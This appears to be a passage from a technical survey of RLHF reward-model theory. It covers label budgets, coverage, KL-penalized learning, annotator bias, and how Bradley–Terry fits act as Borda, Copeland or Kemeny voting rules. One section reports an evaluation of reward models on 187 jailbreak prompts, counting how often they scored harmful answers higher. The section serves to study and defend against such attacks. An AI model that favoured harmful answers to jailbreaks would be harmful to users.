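A small average error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy, because the highest-scoring answers may be ones that annotators rarely compared. Suppose answer C wins the only comparison it appears in. The fit can then give C a very high score, and a policy that maximizes the reward will always choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which such a policy falls short of the best expected reward by at least 0.1 on average, for every number of comparisons n above 1.

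Their remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest expected reward it would get under any weights consistent with the data. Under the same assumptions as before, the resulting policy's shortfall is at most the fitting error multiplied by a coverage factor,

‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄* − v)‖,

where φ̄* is the average feature vector of the best policy's answers and v is any fixed reference vector, such as the features of a common answer. The factor is large if the best answers differ from v in ways that the compared answers rarely differed from each other. Take a single feature, whether an answer cites a source. If every compared pair differs in it, the factor is 1. If only one pair in 100 does, the factor is 10, and the same guarantee takes 100 times as many labels. No method can do much better in the worst case. For coverage factors up to Λ ≥ 2, more than six features and enough data, Zhu and colleagues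 prove a lower bound proportional to Λ√(d/n).

Their method does not carry over directly to neural networks, but they see the penalty for leaving the reference policy as a practical substitute.

### Faster learning under a KL penalty

The penalty also reduces the number of labels needed. Without it, a small error in the estimated reward can make the policy switch to a worse answer, with a shortfall proportional to the error. With it, the policy changes smoothly, and because the objective is smooth near its maximum, the shortfall is proportional to the squared error divided by λ. The squared error falls as 1/n with n labels, so coming within ε of the best penalized policy takes on the order of 1/(λε) labels instead of 1/ε².

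Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove this for Bradley–Terry labels, a true reward that belongs to the fitted class, and exact optimization. Let M be the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in the class closely, so that log M is roughly proportional to d for linear rewards. Their method uses on the order of

e^B·(D²/λ² + 1/(λε))·log M

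comparisons, where B here bounds the reward and D² bounds how much larger the squared error on any answer can be than the average over the reference policy's answers. They also show that, for small ε and λ < 1/4, some problems require at least on the order of log M/(λε) or log M/ε² comparisons, whichever is smaller.

With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, 1/(λε) is 10,000, while 1/ε² is 1,000,000. This reduction disappears once λ is as small as ε, so it is lost when optimization is strongest. It also applies only to the penalized objective, and a policy can do well on that objective without finding the highest-reward answers.

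The method collects labels in two batches. The first batch uses answers from the reference policy and continues until the fitted reward is accurate to within about λ everywhere. A policy trained on that reward gives the answers that matter with nearly the right probabilities, and the second batch uses answers from this policy. Coverage therefore affects only the size of the first batch, which does not grow as ε shrinks.

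Poor coverage is a bigger problem for a developer who has to work with a fixed dataset. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 1/ε rate is achievable when the data cover the best penalized policy, even if they do not cover other policies. But the paper's lower bound on the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the largest ratio π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). If the reference policy gives an answer once in 1,000 samples and the best policy almost always gives it, that ratio is about 1,000. Deliberately including the rare answer in the comparison set reduces the number of comparisons needed.

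The number of comparisons needed also depends on the form of the penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that the coverage factor disappears for a class of penalties that rise more steeply than the usual KL penalty when the policy favours rare answers. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives a 1/ε rate for the KL divergence with its two policies swapped, again when the data cover the best policy.

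### The cost of learning individual tastes

So far the theory has given everyone the same weights. Fitting d separate weights for each of N people would require at least d comparisons from each, far more than the median of 67 in Community Alignment. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume instead that tastes vary along only k dimensions, with k much smaller than d. Everyone shares a function ψ that reduces the d features to k, and person i has a short vector θᵢ, so that

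rᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ·ψ(φ(x, y)).

Everyone's labels help to estimate ψ, and only θᵢ has to be estimated from person i's own labels. If ψ is linear, there are about dk + Nk unknown numbers instead of Nd. With d = 1,000 features, k = 10 dimensions of taste and Community Alignment's N = 3,603 annotators, that is about 46,000 unknowns instead of 3.6 million, or about 13 per person.

Once ψ is known, the earlier formula gives a mean squared error of about 4k/m for a person who makes m comparisons, if most of the pairs are close in reward for that person. With 67 comparisons, the typical error in a reward gap is about 0.4 for three dimensions and 0.8 for ten. An error of 0.8 is nearly as large as the reward gap that produces a 70–30 split, which is 0.85. Reducing the error to 0.2 would take 300 comparisons for three dimensions and 1,000 for ten. A few dozen comparisons are therefore enough to identify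 strong tastes along a few dimensions, but too few to identify subtle tastes along many.

The saving depends on the shared function ψ being able to represent everyone's reward, and on the annotators' tastes varying along all k dimensions. If no annotator cares about a dimension, training on their labels cannot make ψ represent it for a later user who does. Park and colleagues also consider sorting annotators into clusters and learning one reward for each. Each reward is then estimated from more data, but the estimate is biased for people who fit no cluster well.

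### Errors that more labels do not remove

These bounds cover only random error. If the annotators favour A by b percentage points more than the users do, asking more of them won't remove that bias from the estimated split. For a nearly even split, the expected squared error with n labels is about b² + 0.25/n, with b written as a fraction. A two-point bias adds more to this error than random variation does once there are more than 625 labels, and a five-point bias does so after 100. A representative sample of 500 users would therefore estimate the users' split more accurately than a million labels from annotators with a five-point bias.

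More data can make a developer more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose users are evenly split between A and B, but the labeller pool favours A by 52 to 48. With 4,900 labels, the developer has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant preference that users do not have, and with 100,000 the developer is almost certain to find one. Testing on held-out labels from the same pool will not reveal the error.

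Reweighting can correct for groups that are underrepresented in the labels. If half the users belong to a group that supplies 10% of the labels, weighting each group by its share of users removes this imbalance, but 10,000 labels then give only about as much precision as 3,600 from a representative sample. Reweighting cannot recover the views of people the developer never asked, such as non-English speakers in PRISM.

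The choice of answers can also introduce bias. Halpern and colleagues note that a fitted reward can depend on how many near-copies of an answer the comparison set contains. Collecting more labels on answers from the same source does not remove this dependence. Active selection also changes the comparison set, so when people disagree, it may affect which answer ranks first as well as how fast the fit converges. Other facts about a population cannot be learned even from unlimited comparisons of every pair.

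### Setting a budget

These results suggest a procedure:

1. Decide what difference in win rate would change a decision. If it is a distance δ from 50%, plan for about 2/δ² independent labels, and more if each annotator gives many.
2. Multiply by the number of groups that need their own estimate. Let the other groups share a model.
3. For the reward model, run a pilot of several thousand comparisons. Fit the model to a quarter, half and all of them, and measure its loss on people and prompts left out of training. If the theory holds, the part of the loss that more data can remove halves each time n doubles, so the three results give a rough forecast for larger budgets.
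4. Spend most of the money on new people and new prompts. Set aside a small share for asking the same people again, to measure how consistent they are.
5. Hold back part of the budget for a second round on answers from the partly trained policy. Add good answers that the reference policy rarely gives.
6. Have a representative sample judge some of the same pairs as the regular pool. About 1,600 independent judgements from each will usually reveal a five-point difference. If there is one, spend what remains on changing the pool.

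## Which voting rule a fitted reward follows

Even with unlimited labels from the right people, the fitted reward depends on how the loss combines their choices. Suppose five annotators judge three answers to a prompt, consistently and without mistakes. Three rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and most annotators rank it first. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their comparisons gives B the highest score.

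### Why the fit ranks answers by average win rate

An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the other answers. A wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, so its score is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its score is 0.7. C scores 0.2. These scores are the usual Borda counts of 6, 7 and 2 points, divided by the maximum of 10.

The fitted reward puts answers in the order of their Borda scores if each answer has its own freely adjustable score, the labels are plentiful enough to reveal the true win rates, and the developer draws both answers in a pair independently from the same source. Let D(z) be the probability of drawing answer z, and p(y, z) the share of people who prefer y to z. Drawing the same answer twice counts as a tie. The average loss is

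L(r) = −Σ D(y)·D(z)·p(y, z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. For each opponent z, the score r(y) appears in two terms, one for the people who choose y and one for those who choose z. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the two terms together contribute D(y)·D(z) times σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum these contributions sum to zero, which means that for every answer y

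Σ D(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z)·p(y, z), summing over z.

The right side is y's Borda score, and the left side is the average win rate the model predicts for y. Replacing r(y) on the left with a variable t gives f(t) = Σ D(z)·σ(t − r(z)), which is the same function for every answer and increases with t. Each answer y has Borda score f(r(y)), so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

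In the example, solving these equations puts B about 0.31 above A and A about 1.24 above C. The model mispredicts every pair:

| | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

The predicted win rates still have the right averages, 60% for A and 70% for B (the average of 58% and 82%). The error on the first pair matters most because strong optimization magnifies it. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, a policy trained with λ = 0.1 gives B more than 20 times as often as A.

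B comes first because the Borda count treats the number of places between two answers as a measure of how much they differ. The three annotators who prefer A to B rank them one place apart, which gives A a lead of three points. The two who prefer B rank C between B and A, so their preferences count double. B gains four points on A from them and finishes one point ahead.

The condition on how the developer draws pairs matters. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C equally often, but never A with C. B still has a higher average win rate than A, 70% against 60%. But the fit can now match each pair's win rate separately, so it gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. A's average comes from comparisons with a strong opponent, and the fit adjusts for this, as a chess rating does. Active selection of pairs will usually break the condition.

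### From tournaments to language models

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper in which Ernst Zermelo rated the players in a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but all of them assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. A 2009 paper by Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues on Borda voting and Zermelo's ranking states the result in nearly its present form. This version matters for RLHF because it holds for any win rates, including those of a population whose members disagree.

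Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF and also covered the case where one answer wins every vote. Raising that answer's score always reduces the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Adding a small penalty on large scores, (μ/2)·Σ r(y)², gives it one. When all pairs are equally common, the penalty only adds a term to the left side that also increases with r(y), so the order stays the same.

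The theorem also covers DPO under ideal conditions, because DPO then reaches the same policy.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. In the example, it is the annotator's group. It could also be the criterion the annotator applied, the day of the week or a passing lapse of attention. The fit depends only on the resulting win rates, so it combines all these influences by Borda count.

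In one example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward therefore favours answers that leave out the grant, although some students depend on it.

A simulation tests the theorem. Each answer has a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an answer at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values an answer at twice its number and the other half values it at zero. The average value therefore rises steadily across the whole range. But the Borda score falls from 0.9 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it, because half the population ranks the answers above the threshold last. The fitted scores closely follow the Borda scores.

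The researchers then fitted reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. They tested the models on 187 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

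| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the paper's remedy, a distributional reward model, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that is helpful but harmful should get a wide range, because the two kinds of label conflict. The cautious version scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. This reduced harmful preferences to 25, from 47 for the standard model trained on both kinds of label. A second version, which describes the range by a mean and a variance, reduced them only to 38, and agreement on helpfulness dropped slightly.

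The ranges also showed when labels mixed the two criteria. The text could explain a 0.63 share of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.53 for harmlessness labels, but 0.41 for the two together. This could be a useful check, because the score gaps of ordinary reward models barely reflect disagreement.

The experiment is weaker evidence about RLHF in practice than the table suggests. With the original labels, the reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because annotators had mostly judged harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the original criterion. The combined model's 25% lies between 3.7% and 52.4%, but many ways of averaging two criteria would give a figure in that range,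 so the simulation is better evidence for Borda.

### How the comparison set decides the winner

The two annotators' preference for B counts double only because C is in the comparison set. Without C, A beats B three votes to two and scores 0.41 higher. Adding near-copies of an answer also changes the result. The figures in the table hold if annotators split evenly between near-copies of the same answer and treat them alike against other answers.

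| Answers compared | A's score | B's score | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| A, B, C and one near-copy of A | 0.57 | 0.60 | B |
| A, B, C and two near-copies of A | 0.55 | 0.55 | tie |
| A, B, C and three near-copies of A | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |
| A, B, C and three near-copies of B | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |
| A, B, C and three near-copies of C | 0.60 | 0.88 | B |

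Near-copies of B put A ahead too, because what matters is how common C is. Against versions of A or of B, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's. Against C it is 0.4 lower. If C makes up a share c of the answers drawn for comparison, A's advantage is therefore

0.1·(1 − c) − 0.4·c = 0.1 − 0.5c,

and A leads whenever C makes up less than a fifth of them. No annotator's opinion of A or B differs between any two rows of the table.

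In RLHF, a language model usually generates the answers, so the answers it tends to produce determine c. Halpern and colleagues note that sampled answers tend to cluster around a few kinds of content and style, which makes near-copies common. Sampling and filtering largely determine how many versions of an answer end up in the data.

An election also has a fixed list of candidates. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, cited by An and Du, observe that a language model's possible answers instead form a vast, structured space and that the model changes as developers collect data. Training in rounds can therefore reverse the ranking. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often. The first fit ranks B first, and training with λ = 1 produces a policy that gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. If the developer draws new pairs from this policy and fits the reward again, C's share is below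 one fifth, and the same annotators' labels put A first.

### Discounting near-duplicates

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate can't change the outcome. The Borda count fails this test. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to answers that are similar but not identical. They require that adding an answer close enough to an existing one leaves all existing scores almost unchanged, and that the two similar answers score almost the same. They prove that the standard fit violates this requirement even with the true win rates.

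They propose giving each answer a weight. An embedding model first turns each answer into a point in space, so that similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight w(y) is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The new loss multiplies each comparison by both answers' weights:

−Σ w(y)·w(z)·p(y, z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (μ/2)·Σ w(y)·r(y)².

The earlier derivation still holds with w in place of D, so the fitted reward ranks answers by their weighted average win rate. Near-copies share the weight of one region, so a crowded region of opponents no longer gets extra weight in that average.

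Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square in which answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. In the five-annotator example, if A, B and C start with equal weights, adding near-copies of A leaves C's weight close to a third, so B stays first however many copies are added.

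The guarantee holds if annotators' opinions change gradually across the space and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair. But developers often compare each sampled answer only once, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first.

They also tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted loss gave nearly the same scores on both datasets. The researchers built this case to show that the problem can occur and don't claim to know how often it does.

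The weights also depend on how one measures distance. Two answers that recommend 500 mg and 5,000 mg of a painkiller have nearly the same text, but the difference matters to the user. An embedding that puts them close together violates the theorem's assumption, because opinions change abruptly between them. The choice of space also affects the weights. The Paris test used a high-dimensional cube, and most points in such a cube probably correspond to no text anyone would write, yet these empty regions help determine the weights. In the example, B wins if C's region fills more than a fifth of the space, and A wins if it fills less. The method therefore keeps the ranking stable when someone adds copies, but the ranking now depends partly on the embedding, as it depended on sampling before.

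### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. The fit still ranks answers by average win rate, but each win rate is now 1 for a majority win and 0 for a loss. An answer's average is then the share of opponents it beats, and ranking by this share is the *Copeland rule*. In the example, A beats both opponents and scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.

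A Condorcet winner beats every opponent, so it always comes first under this rule, whichever other answers are in the set. Near-copies can still decide the result when there is a cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer has one win. If the set also includes a near-copy of A that ties with A, C beats both of them and comes first with two wins out of three.

The Copeland rule also ignores the size of a majority, so 51% counts as much as 99%. Applying it exactly requires knowing which side has the majority, and that is often uncertain with only a few labels per pair. Suppose the five annotators represent a large population that splits the same way, and a developer sends each pair to three people drawn at random. The majority of the three then prefers A to B only 65% of the time. Over many labels, A's average win rate is 0.65 and B's is 0.68, so B still comes first.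 With five people per pair, the rates are 0.68 and 0.66, and A comes first. Majority labels from small panels produce a rule somewhere between Borda and Copeland, so changing the panel size can change the winner.

### Losses designed as voting rules

Changing the loss can change the rule without altering the labels. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design smooth losses to imitate particular rules. Let Δ be the reward gap between the two answers in a pair, and let s be +1 if the annotator chose the first answer and −1 otherwise. One of their losses is

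σ(−sΔ/τ).

As τ approaches zero, this becomes 1 if the reward contradicts the label and 0 if it agrees. The total is then the number of contradicted labels, and *Kemeny's rule* chooses the ranking that minimizes it. Of the 15 pairwise preferences in the example, the ranking A > B > C contradicts four, B > A > C contradicts five, and B > C > A contradicts six. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first.

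The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between two correctly ordered options widens, so the unanimous votes for B over C keep raising B's score after it has passed C's. With the Kemeny loss, a correctly ordered pair has almost no effect once the gap is more than small. An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks, any limit of the best-fitting rewards gives a Kemeny ranking, or the closest ranking the reward model can represent.

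Their proof does not establish whether training finds that minimum. The logistic loss is convex when the scores can be adjusted freely, so any local minimum is also a global one. The Kemeny loss is not convex, and it is almost flat for pairs that the reward gets badly wrong as well as for pairs it gets clearly right, so training may do little to correct a large error.

They also propose a loss for the Copeland rule,

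−s·tanh(β·(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (μ/2)·Δ²,

but the evidence that it implements the rule is weaker. One theorem shows that, for a single pair, the fitted gap favours the majority's choice. The logistic loss has the same property. Another takes a finished reward function and shows that the tanh term counts how many opponents each answer outscores. Neither establishes which reward minimizes the loss over several answers. In fact, when μ is very small, the tanh term approaches a fixed value for each label the reward contradicts and the opposite value for each label it matches. The total then again depends on the number of contradicted labels, which is Kemeny's criterion. Both rules elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, so the choice between them affects first place only when there isn't.

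An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences, without human labels or a language model. Each test used five, seven or nine answers, with a separate score fitted freely to each. The logistic loss often missed the Condorcet winner, while the Kemeny loss always selected it. The Copeland loss selected it reliably except when majorities were very narrow.

Fitting a reward to anonymous comparisons cannot reproduce some voting rules, whatever loss is used. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair of answers splits evenly. The same is true if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, but then A and C get the first places instead of B and C. Plurality and instant runoff depend on first places, so pairwise win rates don't contain enough information to apply them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award fixed points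 for each place in a ranking, win rates determine the outcome only for the Borda count and its rescaled versions.

### Whether Borda is a good rule

Borda, Copeland and Kemeny produce the same ranking if all annotators share the same values and differ only by Bradley–Terry noise. The choice between them matters only when annotators have stable disagreements.

In that case, the best argument for Borda is that it favours answers with broad support. In the example, B is nobody's last choice, whereas two of the five annotators rank A last. If a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, many people would accept overruling a narrow majority to avoid the answer that a large minority likes least. Borda also never picks an answer that loses every pairwise vote, because such an answer scores below the average of 0.5. When every answer has a free score, the rule also satisfies unanimity, but with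 a less flexible reward model it may not.

An answer can also have broad support without anybody liking it very much. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda favours bland alternatives over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That may be a good thing for medical advice but probably not for jokes or poems, since a joke that everybody finds mildly amusing can beat one that most people find funnier. The Borda count may contribute to the blandness of chatbots, but strong optimization can also narrow a model's range of answers, and none of these studies separates the two effects.

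The dependence on the comparison set is harder to defend. A third answer arguably reveals how strongly people feel about the other two, as C seems to do for the two annotators who rank A last, but only if the set is a sensible scale for measuring preferences. An accidental mixture of paraphrases is not. A developer who wants to keep Borda could fix a varied set of opponents for each prompt and use it in every round of training. The developer could also refit the reward with some types of answer weighted up or down, which would take little compute. If the top answer changes, as it does here when C's share falls below a fifth, the developer's choice of comparison set is determining the winner.

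## When the fitted reward overrules unanimous annotators

The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so raising one answer's score usually changes others. The model can therefore rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A to B, which no standard voting rule does.

### One set of weights for all answers

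In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the problem in a model they call linear social choice. Each answer y has a known list of features φ(y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(y). Each annotator ranks answers by their own weighted sum of these features, but the fitted reward must use one θ for everyone. This resembles training a new final layer on a language model whose other layers stay fixed.

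*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) illustrates the problem with one annotator and three answers, each with two features: A = (−0.1, 0.1), B = (0, 0) and C = (1, 0). If the annotator weights the features 0.5 and 1, the answers are worth 0.05, 0 and 0.5 respectively, so the annotator ranks them C, A, B. Now suppose θ must have length 1. The table gives the Bradley–Terry loss for the annotator's weights, rescaled to length 1, and for the weights that minimize the total loss.

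| Comparison | Difference in features | Loss, annotator's weights (0.45, 0.89) | Loss, best weights (1.00, 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | (1, 0) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| C over A | (1.1, −0.1) | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| A over B | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total | | 1.68 | 1.34 |

The best weights give A a reward of −0.09 and B a reward of 0, which reverses the annotator's preference. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length of θ as a budget. The difference vectors for the two comparisons with C point in nearly the same direction and are more than seven times as long as the one for A and B. Putting the budget into the first feature therefore greatly lowers the loss on those two comparisons and slightly raises it on the comparison of A and B. Any weights of length 1 that rank A above B have a total loss of at least 1.49.

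Without the limit, the fit could multiply the annotator's own weights by a large number, rank everything correctly and bring the loss close to zero. But when several annotators disagree, their disagreement acts as a limit. If they split two to one on a pair, a very large reward gap in either direction gives a high loss, because it confidently contradicts at least one label.

The next example follows the same authors' construction and puts no limit on θ. Two annotators care only about detail and rank the answers D, C, A, B. A third cares only about caution and ranks them A, B, C, D, so all three prefer A to B.

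| Answer | Detail | Caution | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 0.32 |
| D | 5 | −6 | 0.85 |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of −0.06 and caution a weight of −0.19, although nobody wants less of either. The annotators split two to one on every pair except A and B. If A and B were the same answer, the best fit to those split votes would put C about 0.52 ahead of B and D about 0.36 ahead of C. C's lead over B equals the weight on detail minus twice the weight on caution, and D's lead over C equals four times the difference between the two weights. Both weights must be negative to produce these leads. The unanimous votes for A over B raise the weights, but A and B have such similar features that the effect is too small to make the sum of the weights positive. If each answer could have its own score, independent of its features,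 the fit would follow the Borda count and put A ahead of B by 5 points to 2.

The example also violates *pairwise majority consistency*. If the majority preferences over all pairs form a ranking that the reward model can represent, this condition requires the fitted reward to give that ranking. Here the majority ranking is D, C, A, B, and a reward based on detail alone would produce it.

### How far the failure extends

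Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry loss. Their theorem covers every convex loss that never decreases as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen one's, and that is lower when the chosen answer leads by some margin than at a tie. This includes the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. For each such loss, there are answers and annotators for which the best linear reward violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem holds even if the developer knows every annotator's full ranking, so more labels would not help.

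Their proof starts with answers at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) and adds a near-copy of each. They place the last copy so that every annotator prefers it to the original but it scores lower under the fitted weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that the published proof uses an incorrect weight vector. The theorem still holds, because a vector with much more weight on the second feature gives the ranking the proof needs.

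Hollender and Kraiczy show that two more flexible kinds of reward model do not solve the problem. With two features and three annotators, polynomial rewards of any fixed degree d can violate both conditions on a set of d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two can also violate unanimity, for a suitable finite bound on their parameters. Both proofs use enough answers that the model is not flexible enough to adjust its scores separately for the one pair on which everyone agrees.

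These results show that every model of fixed size fails on some dataset. For any given dataset, though, a model flexible enough to give each answer its own score would satisfy unanimity on those answers. With d features, a linear reward can do this for up to d + 1 answers in general position, so a 768-dimensional embedding places no real restriction on four answers to one prompt. The restriction comes from using the same weights for thousands of prompts.

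The theorems' implications are less clear for a large reward model trained end to end. They assume fixed features, but Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the embedding along with the final layer. The proofs also assume that training finds the exact minimum, and they use answers positioned to cause a failure. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

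The reversed pairs in these constructions also lie close together, so the reward gap in the wrong direction is small, at 0.03 in the example with detail and caution. Even with λ = 0.1, a policy that started with A and B equally likely would produce B only about 30% more often than A. But answers that are close in an embedding can still differ in ways that matter, such as the painkiller dose they give.

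Complete agreement is also rare in a large pool of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few principles act as the voters, as they could in Constitutional AI. An answer could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### Changing the rule

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting the reward to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards and essentially every nondecreasing loss. But neither this method nor any other linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes the majority preferences form a ranking that no linear reward can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair, and majority labels don't show whether the vote on that pair was 51% or 100%. Kemeny's rule, restricted to the rankings a linear reward can produce, can also violate unanimity.

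Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. An answer that most annotators rank first also comes first, and the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up.

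The guarantee depends on every annotator's ranking being linear in the features. Each of those rankings respects all the unanimous preferences, so the rule always has at least one to choose from. If the assumption fails, there may be no linear ranking that respects them all, and the rule returns nothing. The developer also needs to know which preferences are unanimous and which option the majority prefers in each pair, and learning this takes many labels per pair.

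The rule determines only the order of the answers, but the trained policy also depends on the gaps between their scores. Many weight vectors can produce the same order with different gaps, so a developer who used this rule would still have to decide how large the gaps should be.

### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the data. They treat each comparison as a vector, the difference between the two answers' features. If these vectors all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, the best linear reward satisfies unanimity. This holds for convex losses like the logistic one, as long as at least two annotators have different weight directions. The result also covers pairs that nobody has compared.

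The proof relies on symmetry. With evenly spread comparisons, the loss from one annotator's labels depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights. If θ gets a unanimous preference wrong, one can turn it towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing its length, so that it moves closer to every annotator's weights. This lowers the loss for all of them, so the original θ did not minimize the loss.

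The lengths may vary as long as they follow the same bounded distribution in every direction and for every annotator. But unanimity fails in an example from Hollender and Kraiczy, where the directions are uniform and the lengths depend on the direction. Equal lengths don't guarantee unanimity either when some directions are much more common than others. In the earlier example with one annotator, rescaling all three difference vectors to length 1 puts A back above B, but only barely, because two of the three comparisons still favour the first feature.

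A developer can equalize lengths inside the loss by dividing each difference vector by its length. To even out the directions, the developer has to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rescaled vectors vary most. They do not say how many comparisons would be enough. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, perfectly even coverage is probably impossible, since many directions may not match the difference between any two answers a person could write.

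Pairwise majority consistency can still fail when the data are perfectly even. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the condition is desirable here. If a share p of annotators has one set of weights and the rest have another, the condition requires the reward to follow the first group entirely when p is 51% and the second group entirely when p is 49%. A gradual change seems more reasonable for a model serving both groups, although a narrow majority will then sometimes lose.

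### Adding a correction for each answer

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and add a separate correction, or *slack*, ε(y) to the linear score of each answer y, so the reward becomes θ·φ(y) + ε(y). A linear program, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, finds the smallest total slack that puts the preferred answer ahead by a fixed margin on every unanimous pair and on the majority pairs. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the program drops some of the non-unanimous ones. It also limits the size of each weight, because large weights could otherwise make the margin trivial to meet.

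The program has a solution for any preferences and any features. The corrected reward satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and it ranks any Condorcet winner first. The total slack indicates how far the preferences are from what the features can express. If the total is zero, a linear reward can satisfy all the constraints without correction. A positive total doesn't rule this out, because the required margin may be too large for the permitted weights.

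The slack belongs to particular answers in the dataset. A new answer has none, so a deployed model has to use θ alone, which the guarantees do not cover. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that applies whenever the linear part on its own falls short of the required margin.

They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements. They sampled 500 questions and represented each statement by a fixed 768-dimensional embedding. The table shows how often θ alone reversed the group's preference.

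| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

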